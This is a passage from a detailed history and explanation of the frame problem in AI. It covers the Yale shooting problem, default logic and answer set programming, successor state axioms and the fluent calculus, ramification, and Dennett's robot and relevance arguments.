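Hanks and McDermott knew of proposals that would give the right answer, but didn't think these rescued the approach. Circumscription had been attractive because one simple formula, the same for every subject, was supposed to pick out the sensible conclusions. Under the new proposals, somebody first had to decide on other grounds which conclusions were sensible, and then find a special axiom that produced them. Hanks and McDermott objected that "the criteria are justifying the axiom rather than the other way around".

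In "A Critique of Pure Reason", published in 1987 after circulating in draft, McDermott turned against the whole logical programme, of which he had been a leading member. Its members aimed to write down what people know as axioms and work out later how a program would use them. This approach makes sense only if much of thinking is deduction, and McDermott came to believe that it isn't. He rejected each defence that logicists might offer, using the shooting problem as his main evidence against the appeal to nonmonotonic logic. Doyle, who had helped develop one of the logics that failed, largely agreed in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987).

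In his notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics" (1986), a reply to an earlier version of the shooting paper, McCarthy was surprised that the paper drew such general conclusions from so little evidence. He argued that establishing a negative result would require finding some general property of the reasoning that no logical system could have. This had happened once before, when people noticed that common sense is nonmonotonic and that all existing logic was monotonic. By October, he reported in his notes on McDermott's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1986) that his own group had produced two formalisms in which Fred dies. He granted that working out what must have happened from an empty soda cup involves more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is an essential part of it.

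McCarthy was right that the anomaly could be repaired. The complaint about method is harder to dismiss, because everyone working on the repairs already knew the intended conclusion, which was that Fred dies.

### Three repairs

The most direct repair uses the order of events to conclude that Fred dies. The abnormality occurs at the shot in the model where he dies, but earlier, during the wait, in the model where the gun becomes unloaded. Yoav Shoham proposed a logic that selects models in which abnormalities occur as late as possible. Vladimir Lifschitz, a logician who worked with McCarthy, devised a form of circumscription that lets the designer specify that earlier abnormalities be minimised first.

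Assuming that changes happen as late as possible gives bad results when a program has to reason from effects to causes. In a variant called the Stanford murder mystery, nobody knows whether the gun was loaded. Somebody shoots at Fred and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. The obvious inference is that the gun was loaded and the shot killed him. But a program that follows this rule will infer that the gun was empty and that Fred dropped dead during the wait, since this delays the abnormality by one step.

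Another repair gives causation a predicate of its own. McCarthy had suggested in his January notes that axioms treating causes as things might work, and Lifschitz wrote some. McCarthy appended them to a draft of McCarthy's *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Simplified a little, the particular facts are:

`causes(load, loaded, true)`
`causes(shoot, alive, false)`
`precond(loaded, shoot)`

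General axioms add that an action has its effects if its preconditions hold, and that a fluent changes only when a successful action causes it to. The program then minimises `causes` and `precond` instead of abnormality. Because `causes` has no situation argument, shooting is listed as a cause of death whether or not the gun is loaded in S2. Unloading the gun during the wait would therefore not shorten the list of causes, and would add an entry, `causes(wait, loaded, false)`, which minimisation rules out. This approach requires the designer to describe change as something actions cause directly, so indirect effects, such as a spoon moving with the cup that holds it, need additional treatment.

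Andrew Baker's repair, published in full in 1991, keeps the abnormality predicate but changes which other parts of the model may vary when it is minimised. Hanks and McDermott had let the facts true in each situation vary, so the program could avoid an abnormal shot by making the gun unloaded in S2. Baker held those facts fixed and let the situation each action leads to, given by the `result` function, vary instead. He also added an axiom that every possible combination of fluents occurs in some situation.

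There is then always a situation in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, and shooting him there is abnormal, whether or not the story ever reaches that situation. A model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait still has this abnormality and adds another. The model in which Fred dies now has strictly fewer abnormalities, so McCarthy's original criterion selects it without any preference about time. The change is natural because what would happen if someone fired a loaded gun does not depend on whether anyone ever has the chance to fire it.

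### How the frame default came back

According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, in 1987 nobody had used Reiter's rule to describe a specific domain, no software could reason with it, and the Yale result had made default logic look unpromising. But he points out that Hanks and McDermott had never tested the rule. Although Sandewall recalls them using Reiter's formulation, their paper supports Lifschitz. The default they tested lets a program assume `¬AB(f, e, s)` whenever that is consistent, and persistence then follows by axiom 4.

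However, the frame default alone would not have avoided the problem. Suppose the effect of the shot is an ordinary implication: if the gun is loaded in S2, Fred is not alive in S3. The default allows the conclusion that Fred is still alive in S3. By contraposition, the gun is then not loaded in S2, which blocks the default that would have kept it loaded. The result is again an extension in which the gun becomes unloaded without cause.

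Either of two changes removes the anomaly. The first is to use a default very like Sandewall's original, as Paul Morris showed in 1987. Under this default, the gun stays loaded unless the program can prove that it stopped being loaded, and Fred's survival doesn't prove that. The second is to make the effect of the shot a one-way rule of inference, so that the program can infer Fred's death from a loaded gun but can't infer from his survival that the gun was unloaded. Lifschitz adopts this second change, which came naturally from logic programming.

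A logic program consists of rules with a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right. The programming language Prolog handles negated conditions by "negation as failure", which means that it accepts `not p` if it tries to prove `p` and fails. In 1987 researchers noticed that rules with such conditions behave like Reiter's defaults. Prolog, which was already in use when Reiter published his paper, had been a partial implementation of default logic all along.

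Some programs make Prolog loop until it runs out of memory, such as the two rules "p if not q" and "q if not p". Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz defined the answer sets of a program, which correspond to Reiter's extensions. This pair of rules has two answer sets, {p} and {q}. From 1997, software called answer set solvers could find such sets, using methods borrowed from satisfiability solvers, which search quickly for truth values that make a large collection of formulas true. Answer set programming consists of writing a problem as a logic program and using an answer set solver to find its answer sets.

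In the input language of one solver, clingo, the shooting story needs only a few lines:

```
next(0,1).  next(1,2).  next(2,3).
occurs(load,0).  occurs(wait,1).  occurs(shoot,2).
holds(alive,0).  -holds(loaded,0).

holds(loaded,T1) :- next(T,T1), occurs(load,T).
-holds(alive,T1) :- next(T,T1), occurs(shoot,T), holds(loaded,T).

holds(F,T1)  :- next(T,T1), holds(F,T),  not -holds(F,T1).
-holds(F,T1) :- next(T,T1), -holds(F,T), not holds(F,T1).
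```

The sign `:-` means "if". A minus sign before a statement means that the statement is false, while `not` means only that the program cannot derive it. The first three lines give the times, the events and the starting facts, and the next two rules give the effects of loading and shooting. The last two rules are frame defaults, one for facts that are true and one for facts that are false.

At time 1 the gun is loaded. No rule yields `-holds(loaded,2)`, so the frame default keeps it loaded through the wait. The shot then yields `-holds(alive,3)`, which blocks the default that would have kept Fred alive. The program has exactly one answer set, and in it Fred is dead at time 3. A rival answer set would need a rule concluding that the gun is unloaded at time 2, and the program has no such rule.

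By 2001 the RCS Advisor, a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre when parts of its Reaction Control System had failed, used the same default. One of its rules states that a wire keeps its signal from one moment to the next unless the program can derive otherwise. Its designers could have used successor state axioms, which list everything that can change each fluent, but those lists would have had to cover the many indirect effects of flipping a switch in the shuttle. With the frame default, they could state that flipping a switch changes the switch and have the program derive the rest from rules about the plumbing and wiring. Lifschitz (2012), in *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, gives an everyday example. If Bob walks into a room holding his phone, a general rule about held objects implies that the phone is in the room too, so the description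 of entering doesn't need to mention phones.

This is good evidence that Reiter's rule works, and that McDermott was too pessimistic about what a default could do in practice. It is weaker evidence for the original hope that a designer could write true statements in any convenient form and leave the logic to find the sensible conclusions, because whether Fred dies depends on the designer knowing to write the shot as a one-way rule. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński likewise describe a persistence rule as an important part of a solution but "not nearly enough" by itself. The two frame rules are short, but before the solver searches, it replaces their variables with particular fluents and times, so a story with a thousand fluents and a thousand steps can produce about a million instances of each rule.

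## Exact rules for change, and what they leave unsolved

After the Yale shooting problem, most logicians tried to repair their default rules. A few noticed that they could use classical logic instead if, for each possible change in a fluent, the designer listed the only actions that could cause it. The designer would then not have to state what each action leaves unchanged.

### Listing the possible causes

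Andrew Haas proposed axioms of this kind in 1987, for a robot that does one thing at a time. Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, developed the idea and named it explanation closure, because the axioms close the list of possible explanations for a change. A slightly simplified version of his main example is:

`holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, result(a, s)) → a = putdown(x) ∨ a = drop(x)`

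If the robot held x before action a and no longer holds it afterwards, then a was either putting x down or dropping it. Suppose that the robot is holding box B and walks across the room. If it no longer had B, this axiom would imply that walking is the same action as putting B down or dropping it. That contradicts the program's unique names axioms, which state that actions with different names are different actions, so the robot still has B.

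The proof used no axiom about walking and holding. The same closure axiom covers painting, waving and anything else the robot can do without letting go. Schubert expects this approach to need far fewer axioms, because most actions leave most fluents unchanged and only a few actions change any given fluent. In simple worlds, a designer who has written "an object changes colour if someone paints or dyes it" only has to change "if" to "if and only if", so the full set of axioms grows by at most a constant factor. Schubert admits that this is a claim about how people naturally describe actions and that he can't prove it.

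Closure axioms also avoid some unwarranted conclusions that default rules produce. Suppose that a dropped cup breaks if it is fragile, and nobody knows whether this one is. The designer can still state that nothing breaks unless the robot drops it. After the robot drops the cup, the program correctly leaves open whether it broke. Circumscription, which minimizes change, would imply that the cup survived and therefore wasn't fragile. If the cup was whole before some unknown action and broken afterwards, the closure axiom implies that the robot dropped it.

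### Reiter's successor state axiom

In 1991 Reiter showed how to derive closure axioms mechanically from the effect axioms and combine the two. Take a fluent F. Let γ⁺ be a condition that covers every way an action can make F true, and let γ⁻ cover every way an action can make it false. The effect axioms for F then come to:

`γ⁺(a, s) → F(result(a, s))`
`γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(result(a, s))`

If these really are all the ways F can change, two closure axioms are also true:

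`¬F(s) ∧ F(result(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)`
`F(s) ∧ ¬F(result(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)`

As long as no action makes F both true and false, all four are together equivalent to one successor state axiom:

`F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))`

The sign ↔ means "if and only if". F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action didn't make it false. This has the same form as the STRIPS rule for updating a database, but it is an ordinary statement of classical logic, true or false in any situation, including ones that never occur.

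For the colour of a block that a robot can paint and move, the axiom is:

`colour(x, c, result(a, s)) ↔ a = paint(x, c) ∨ (colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d(a = paint(x, d) ∧ d ≠ c))`

Here ∃d means "there is a d such that". Suppose again that block A is red, and the robot paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. After the painting, A is blue, because the action was painting it blue. It is no longer red, because the robot painted it a different colour. After the move, A is still blue, because it was blue before and moving is not painting. The program needs no frame axiom to prove this, and the contradiction that ruled out a universal law of persistence doesn't arise.

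A full theory has one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action, stating when the action is possible. Ten actions and twenty fluents therefore need 30 axioms, where the older method needed up to 200 frame axioms in addition to the descriptions of effects. A hundred actions and a thousand fluents need 1,100 axioms, compared with up to 100,000 frame axioms. These totals exclude the unique names axioms, which follow a fixed pattern and so don't have to be written one by one. The new axioms are longer than frame axioms, but they mention only what actions change.

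This makes exceptions harder to add. Moving a block into a pot of paint changes its colour, and with a default rule the designer could simply add a statement saying so. Adding that statement to a theory that already contains the colour axiom produces a contradiction, because the axiom implies that a moved block keeps its colour. The designer has to add the new effect to the original list and derive the colour axiom again. So the method still relies on reasoning that new information can overturn, but that reasoning now happens when the designer compiles the theory, before the program starts to use it.

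### Knowing all the causes

Reiter called his proposal "a simple solution (sometimes)" in the title of his paper. It depends on the completeness assumption that the effect axioms describe every way each fluent can change. If the designer omits the effect of bleach on color, the program will prove that a blue block is still blue after being bleached.

Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, argues that the assumption fails even in some simple worlds. A robot that goes to a table ends up next to the table, and perhaps also next to a chair beside it. The effect axiom "going to x puts the robot next to x" is true, but Reiter's method would turn it into the false claim that going to x is the only way to end up next to x. Schubert prefers to state effects and explanations separately. Under his closure axiom, the robot comes to be next to x only if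 it goes to x or to something near x. The program can then conclude that the robot has not ended up next to a lamp across the room, while leaving open whether it is next to the chair.

Both approaches also require the program to know which actions took place. Schubert thinks this takes only practical certainty, not omniscience, and that such certainty usually has an identifiable source. Someone in the room can see who is painting what. A planner can arrange for nobody else to interfere. In the Yale story, the reader knows that nobody unloaded the gun, because the narrator would have mentioned it.

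Schubert supports this last point by adding a sentence to the story. Suppose it said that another action either did or did not take place between the loading and the shot. This is a tautology, so no reasonable logic could yield fewer conclusions because of it. Yet a reader who sees it is no longer sure that the gun is loaded. If Schubert is right, our confidence that Fred dies comes partly from the conventions of storytelling, and it was a mistake to expect to derive it in a logic from a literal translation of the sentences. This partly answers Hanks and McDermott, but it leaves the job of finding the sensible conclusion to whoever writes the axioms.

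### Updating the whole state at once

Successor state axioms reduce how much has to be written, but they do not solve the inferential frame problem, because the program still has to trace each fact back to the start one action at a time. Logicians call this regression. Each fact must be traced separately, so tracing twenty facts through a thousand actions takes 20,000 applications of the axioms. Thielscher developed a version of the fluent calculus, another formalism, to avoid this work.

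His example is a murder. A witness sees a man pour milk into his aunt's tea, and she drinks it and dies of poisoning. The nephew had no chance to poison the tea beforehand, so the milk must have been poisoned. To prove this with successor state axioms, the program must first prove in a separate step that the aunt was still alive after the milk went in, and do the same for any other fact it needs.

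The fluent calculus treats the whole state of the world as a single object, built from the facts that hold in it with the joining sign ∘. Before the milk goes in, the state is:

`Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ z`

The variable z stands for whatever else is true, known or unknown, except that it doesn't include `Poisoned(Tea)`. An action's update axiom describes only the difference between the old state and the new one. If the milk is poisoned, mixing it in gives the old state with `Poisoned(Tea)` joined on. Otherwise, the state stays the same. Drinking poisoned tea removes `Alive(Aunt)`. After the two actions there are two possibilities:

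| | State at the end |
|---|---|
| The milk was poisoned | `Alive(Nephew) ∘ Poisoned(Tea) ∘ z` |
| The milk was not poisoned | `Alive(Nephew) ∘ Alive(Aunt) ∘ z` |

The aunt is dead, so the milk was poisoned. Each action took one update, however many facts z contains, and the fact that the nephew is alive carried over without any computation. STRIPS also carried over unmentioned facts this way, but its planner needed a complete description of the world. Here, the program starts without information about whether the milk is poisoned.

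An action with several conditional effects, however, may need a separate update axiom for every combination of them, which means up to 1,024 axioms for ten effects. Thielscher finds this acceptable because most actions have few effects. The method also loses its advantage for an action such as exploding a bomb that destroys everything nearby, because the axiom can't list the effects in advance and the program has to work them out.

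Schubert had reached a related result in a different way, showing that the STRIPS strategy of leaving unmentioned facts in the database is sound deduction, given suitable closure axioms. These results considerably weaken McDermott's objection about the length of proofs.

### Turning on a pump

So far, each effect has followed directly from an action. The ramification problem arises when effects are indirect, like the spoon's moving with the cup. McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, works through a case from a power plant. A pump sends water to a tank called a header, and one of the plant's constraints is:

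`working(power, s) ∧ working(pump, s) ∧ on(pump, s) → flowing(s)`

At first the power supply and the pump both work, the pump is off and no water is flowing into the header. Someone turns the pump on. The only direct effect is that the pump is on, and the constraint must still be true afterwards. There are three ways to satisfy it with a single further change:

- Water starts to flow.
- The pump breaks.
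- The power supply fails.

Minimizing the number of changes doesn't settle which of these is right, just as it didn't settle whether Fred died or the gun unloaded itself. Anyone who knows about pumps would choose the first. McIlraith argues that the designer has already indicated this choice by putting `flowing` on the right of the arrow, as the effect of the other conditions. Classical logic doesn't capture this, because "if the pump is on and everything works, water flows" is equivalent to "if no water flows, the pump is off or something is broken".

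Her method uses the hint to compile the constraint into the successor state axioms. For each fluent, it collects the effect axioms and the constraints that have that fluent on the right, and then assumes that these cover every way the fluent can change. For the flow of water this gives:

```
flowing(result(a, s)) ↔
    manual_filling(result(a, s))
    ∨ (working(power, result(a, s)) ∧ working(pump, result(a, s))
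         ∧ on(pump, result(a, s)))
    ∨ (flowing(s) ∧ a ≠ stop_siphon)
```

Water flows after an action if someone is filling the header by hand, if the pump is running properly, or if the water was already flowing and nobody stopped the siphon that keeps it going. This axiom still refers to other fluents after the action, so the method replaces each of them using its own successor state axiom. For example, the pump is on afterwards if the action was turning it on, or if it was already on and the action wasn't turning it off. The finished axiom refers only to the action and the situation before it.

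Turning on the pump now makes the water flow. The two unwanted outcomes disappear because the power supply and the pump also have successor state axioms, and turning on the pump isn't an action that can break either device.

McIlraith's title, like Reiter's, qualifies its claim with the word "sometimes". Her replacement procedure ends only if the connections between fluents contain no loops, so it doesn't cover a plant with feedback. The finished axioms can also become extremely long, and she recommends stopping at the intermediate form when they do. The axioms must also be consistent. For example, if stopping the siphon always stops the water, and a running pump always makes it flow, the designer must rule out stopping the siphon while the pump is running.

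Thielscher computes indirect effects as they occur instead of compiling them. In his version of the Yale story, the victim is a turkey that was walking, and under a causal rule, a turkey that becomes dead also stops walking. The program applies such rules one after another until nothing further changes. In both methods, somebody has to supply the direction of causation, because a constraint such as "no walking turkey is dead" doesn't contain it.

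### Chance, time and simultaneous actions

Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) list what the basic formalism leaves out, including how long actions take, simultaneous actions, hidden actions by outsiders, and continuous motion. Researchers have produced extensions for most of these. The fluent calculus can describe tossing a coin by giving two possible new states, one with heads and one without. Schubert's approach has an advantage over frame axioms when actions are simultaneous. The frame axiom "Walking leaves the robot holding what it held" is false if the robot can drop things as it walks. Schubert's approach instead states that the robot stops holding something only if it puts it down or drops it, which remains true.

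Reiter's solution fits actions with uncertain outcomes less well. Craig Boutilier and Nir Friedman drew on it for a logic of such actions, but found they had to abandon some of its main intuitions. One version of the situation calculus handles continuous change by letting quantities vary between actions. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) uses this version to define what it means for one action to be the cause of a later condition.

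### How far the logical problem is solved

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray Shanahan judges the logical problem "more-or-less solved" because there are solutions adequate for logic-based AI research. He adds that the problem doesn't come up in the daily work of roboticists who use no symbolic representations. His verdict seems right for the problem McCarthy and Hayes posed, since a designer no longer has to write a statement for every pair of action and fluent.

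Researchers now mostly treat the solution as a starting point. *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression* (2026), which is about updating a logical theory after an action, includes one successor state axiom per fluent in its standard definitions. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) uses the same kind of theory to represent how the parties' obligations change under legal contracts.

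The most concrete recent use is *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026), which models agent harnesses, the software around a language model that gives it tools, carries out its calls and enforces rules. A harness can load a new tool while running, but an ordinary action theory has a fixed list of fluents and causes. Ji therefore divides the theory into modules, each with its own fluents, causal laws and starting values, and adds actions for loading and unloading them.

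One module describes a plugin that prevents an agent from overwriting a file unless it has read the current version. The module needs two fluents, `seen` and `fresh`. Reading the file makes both true, a change by an outside program makes `fresh` false, and writing is impossible unless both are true. Reloading the plugin makes both false, so the agent has to read the file again. In four recorded runs of DeepSeek's harness, the agent attempted 39 operations. The harness carried out 31 and refused eight. The theory correctly predicted whether each operation would be carried out or refused, and the resulting contents of the file.

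Software and industrial plants suit these methods because people built them, and the possible causes of a change are limited and mostly documented, whereas a kitchen has no such documentation. Even in Ji's case, somebody had to write each module before the harness could load it, and OpenAI's Codex helped prepare the encodings.

The choice of fluents matters as much as the list of causes. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. As Shanahan points out, this causes no difficulty for the logic, which can describe the effect in one line. But it shows that "most actions change little" is true only if the vocabulary is sensible, and successor state axioms don't determine which vocabulary is sensible. Schubert read Fodor as demanding that a genuine solution guarantee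 that the right terms exist, and perhaps include a procedure for finding them. He replied that most AI researchers "take a more practical view". That reply is fair for the logical problem, which concerns only what to write down once the terms are settled.

Language models might be able to supply the lists. *Text2World* (2025) is a benchmark in which a model must work out the fluents, preconditions and effects of an activity from a general description that deliberately omits them. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, discuss an earlier system, LLM+AL, in which a language model translated a problem into formal rules for a logical solver. A person sometimes had to step in because the model kept mistranslating. Wu and Liu instead had the language model update the state directly, one action at a time, using a handwritten description of what each action does. This worked well on standard test problems,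 but the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, sometimes changed objects that the action did not affect, a mistake that a successor state axiom rules out. Both models date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models.

A system can also try to learn the rules from experience. In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts the result of each action in a text-based household simulation and turns its wrong predictions into written rules. With one of the models tested, the rules alone raised the share of exactly correct predictions from 3.6% to 7.5%. Records of similar past actions alone raised it to 47%, and the rules and records together raised it to 53%. The records probably helped more partly because a prediction had to match the simulator's wording to count as correct, and the records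 show the model that wording.

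## The wider problem: finding what is relevant in time

With successor state axioms, a program can prove whatever follows from an action. But there are far too many consequences to prove them all, and the axioms don't indicate which are worth proving. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) opens with a story about three robots that fail because of this problem.

### Three robots and a bomb

The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room before the bomb goes off. R1 knew that the bomb was on the wagon too, but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

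R1 considers only the effects it intends. Dennett traces its mistake to the STRIPS assumption, which causes the same trouble with the spoon in the cup. Logicians can now deal with this sort of mistake, which is a case of the ramification problem. With a method like McIlraith's or Thielscher's, a program that has a rule about things on wagons can prove where the bomb will end up.

The designers respond by making the next robot, R1D1, deduce the side effects of its plans. R1D1 forms the same plan and begins to work through the implications. It has just proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon, when the bomb explodes. R1D1's deductions are all correct, and with enough time it would have reached the one about the bomb, but it had no reason to consider the bomb before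 the colour of the walls.

So the designers give the third robot, R2D1, a method for tagging each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and teach it to ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room while the bomb ticks. When the designers yell at it to do something, it answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, and that it lists each one as soon as it finds it irrelevant. It is still doing this when the bomb goes off. R2D1 may tag every implication correctly, but it has to derive each one before tagging it, so it does all of R1D1's work plus the tagging.

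Minsky had already seen this difficulty in logical systems, in a passage that Dennett quotes. Adding axioms to such a system never removes a conclusion, so a designer who adds axioms about relevance will still get all the unwanted theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Dennett concludes that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows and work with a well-chosen part, which it can't choose by examining everything and rejecting the rest. The relevance problem is how a system could do this.

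The designers can't solve this problem by listing topics that R2D1 should always skip. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, varies the story to show why. If the battery were on the floor, it wouldn't matter that the bomb was on the wagon. If the temperature outside the room were −100°C, the cold would freeze the bomb and R1's plan would be safe, but a robot that always skipped temperatures would miss the fact that made it safe.

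R1D1 was badly designed, since a planner that works backwards from its goal, as STRIPS does, would never have made deductions about the colour of the walls. But working backwards would not have prevented R1's mistake, because R1's goal was to get the battery out of the room, and it did. To catch the mistake, R1 would also have needed the goal of keeping the battery in one piece. The designers could add that goal, but the next plan might wreck something else that they hadn't thought to list. Working backwards saves a lot of pointless deduction when the goals are complete, but nobody can write down every goal for a kitchen or a street.

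### What it takes to make a sandwich

Dennett's other example is an ordinary late-night snack. He suspects that there is leftover turkey, mayonnaise and a bottle of beer in the fridge, and bread in the breadbox. He plans to make a sandwich and carry it to the table beside his easy chair, and the plan works.

To do this, he has to know that friction will keep the turkey between the slices while he carries the plate. He has to know that beer poured into a glass is no longer in the bottle, and that he can't spread mayonnaise with his left hand while that hand is holding the jar. He doesn't consciously think about any of this. Dennett thinks philosophers missed such facts because they studied thinking by introspection. A programmer can't miss them, because a computer starts with no knowledge of the world and somebody has to supply every fact.

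Dennett argues that the man uses these facts, even though he is unaware of them, because he would have acted differently if they had been different. Had someone told him that the turkey was poisoned, the beer explosive or the knife too fragile for mayonnaise, he would have changed his plan. The Sphex wasp, in contrast, keeps repeating its routine of checking its burrow until it is exhausted. Behaviour that is sensitive to so many facts must draw on information about them somehow, or it would be "sheer luck or magic". But he should not have to run thousands of tests one after another, because that would take too long.

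This argument probably overstates how much the snacker does in advance. A person who would stop on hearing that the turkey was poisoned need not have considered poison beforehand, since the news could interrupt the plan. Dennett partly allows for this, granting that people plan sloppily and may avoid disasters mainly by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking their progress as they go. But they still have to remember the right story at the right time and recognise trouble when they see it. Someone who hears that the turkey is poisoned sees at once that this matters to the sandwich, while most of what he hears that evening doesn't. Interruptions reduce the planning he has to do, but they don't explain how he recognises which news is relevant.

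Dennett also asks what form all this knowledge could take. He rules out a long list of separate sentences, which would be hopeless to search, and a small set of axioms from which everything else follows, because vast numbers of everyday facts don't follow from one another. The storage has to be compact, since brains are not very large, but he considers speed more important, because he thinks a creature that could solve any problem but took a million years to do it would not be intelligent at all.

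### What makes an idea mean "cookie"

Dennett thinks philosophers overlooked the relevance problem because they took meaning for granted. He illustrates this with an explanation of learning in the style of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that experience connects ideas. Two children grab cookies from a jar without asking. One gets a spanking each time and soon stops. According to this explanation, her idea of reaching for a cookie has become connected to the idea of spanking, which is connected to the idea of pain, so of course she refrains.

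Dennett asks why the idea of pain should have that effect rather than make her pirouette on her left foot, recite poetry or remember her fifth birthday. Those effects would be absurd given what the idea means, but this doesn't explain how something inside her head comes to have the sensible effect. He compares philosophers who stop there to people who claim to explain how a magician saws a lady in half. They say that he only makes it look as though he does, but leave it to others to explain how.

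Dennett thinks an internal item means "cookie" or "pain" only if it interacts with other internal items as something with that meaning should. Nobody had worked out how to build items that do. On this view, R1's symbols were part of its trouble. The token `Bomb` was in R1's database, but it played no part in R1's decision to move the thing the bomb was sitting on, so it was a poor candidate for meaning "bomb". This links relevance to meaning, because bringing up the right knowledge at the right moment is part of what gives a symbol its meaning. Such internal behaviour may not be enough for meaning. Harnad, for one, thinks symbols also need a connection to the things they stand for, such as actual cookies.

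### Is this the problem of induction?

Dennett knew that some people saw the frame problem as an old problem with a new name. A robot needs good expectations about the future, and Hume had already asked what justifies predicting it from past experience. In 1991 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the frame problem is an instance of this problem of induction. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he describes both as problems of "justifying some inferences about the future as opposed to others".

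Dennett had already offered a thought experiment against this. Suppose that R1D1 has somehow solved the problem of induction, so that it assigns the correct probability to every effect of its actions that it could detect. About pulling out the wagon, it believes among other things:

| What R1D1 expects | Probability |
|---|---|
| The wheels will make an audible noise | 0.7864 |
| The door will open inwards | 0.5 |
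| There will be no live elephants in the room | 0.999996 |
| The bomb will stay on the wagon | 0.997 |

R1D1 needs the last of these, and the probabilities don't help it find it. The absence of elephants is more certain and the direction of the door is less certain, but neither is relevant. Even if R1D1 believed exactly what it should about everything, it could still be going through its beliefs when the bomb went off.

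The thought experiment seems decisive for the relevance problem. Fetzer's definition is about which inferences are justified, and all of R1D1's are justified by stipulation. His claim doesn't fit the logical frame problem much better, since nobody doubted that Ann still had her key after opening the safe. Hayes replied to Fetzer in the same 1991 volume, and in a later exchange he and Kenneth Ford went through a long list of problems that people had tied to the frame problem. According to Harnad, they regarded many of these as distinct.

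Still, Fetzer was right that induction and the frame problem are closely related. The philosopher Nelson Goodman had shown that induction depends on the choice of words. He defined "grue" so that it applies to green things before a certain time and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that time is also grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as it supports "all emeralds are green". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fodor's fridgeons show much the same thing about the common-sense law of inertia. Dennett's thought experiment also assumes that R1D1 already knows the probabilities. A robot that had to learn them would need to decide which of countless possible regularities to look for, which is itself a question about relevance. So anyone building a learning robot might have to solve both problems together, even though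 solving induction would not by itself solve the frame problem.

### Stereotypes and giant databases

In the 1970s, some AI researchers hoped to use stereotypes to determine what is relevant. Minsky's frames describe typical situations, and the scripts of Roger Schank and Robert Abelson describe typical sequences of events. The researchers thought everyday situations were variations on a manageable number of themes. A program that recognises a birthday party can assume that there is a cake, watch for the presents and ignore the wiring in the walls, because its frame has no slot for wiring. It avoids R2D1's mistake because it doesn't have to consider the wiring before rejecting it.

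Programs of this kind did well when events followed the stereotype, or departed from it in ways the designer had expected. Otherwise, Dennett reports, they typically could not recover, and behaved like insects whose fixed routines had failed. A snack-making robot, for example, might follow a script that runs from opening the fridge to carrying the plate. If someone has replaced the mayonnaise with concrete, a robot without a step for this will get stuck or make the spreading motions anyway. The designer can add a step for concrete, but the next night the glass may be glued to the shelf. Dennett argues that the designer is, in effect, trying to solve the robot's frame problems before the robot encounters them.

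People also rely on stereotypes, but they make their own, and when these fail they can fall back on a deeper understanding of the situation. Dennett wrote that nobody had a workable idea of how experience guides people in making their scripts. He also stressed that only its designer can improve a script system. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, a set of notes on an early version of the essay, McCarthy (1985) distinguished redesigning a robot, which requires understanding how it works, from telling it a fact, which doesn't. A robot that could use a remark like "that jar is full of concrete" would not need a new script.

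Another approach was to give a program the understanding that scripts lack by typing in what everybody knows. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat led the largest attempt, Cyc, which began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Texas. According to Gryz, the plan was to enter about 100 million assertions by hand. Up to thirty people at a time went through newspaper articles, advertisements and encyclopedia entries sentence by sentence, looking for what a reader must already know to understand them. They entered, for example, that water flows downhill and that you can't walk through a closed door. After six years they had entered over a million assertions, about one per cent of the planned total.

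Cyc was supposed to deduce what it needed when it encountered something new. Dennett's 1988 article *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of working out that sunbathers are rare on Cape Cod in February. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had dismissed such projects in advance, predicting that they would produce only a gigantic, unimaginative expert system. Dennett reports that most leading figures in AI shared these doubts. He also found them plausible, but thought the only way to find out was to build the system.

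A database like Cyc's addresses failures that occur because a program lacks a fact it needs. R1D1, however, had the fact about the bomb but ran out of time before using it. Dennett finds this distinction in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates compares knowledge to birds in an aviary. The owner possesses all the birds he has caught but may have none in his hand. Dennett thinks Plato underestimated how hard it is to get the right bird to come at the right time. Adding birds makes this harder unless the owner also has a better way of calling them.

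McCarthy gives another reason to doubt that more facts would be enough. He observed that most programs generated new facts by unsound methods, which sometimes drew false conclusions from true premises. The programs worked because somebody had debugged the particular facts they ran on, and adding more true facts could make them start producing falsehoods. AI researchers called this brittleness. Lenat and his colleagues had presented Cyc as a cure for it, but if McCarthy was right, a larger database would also need a better reasoning program.

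### Cognitive wheels

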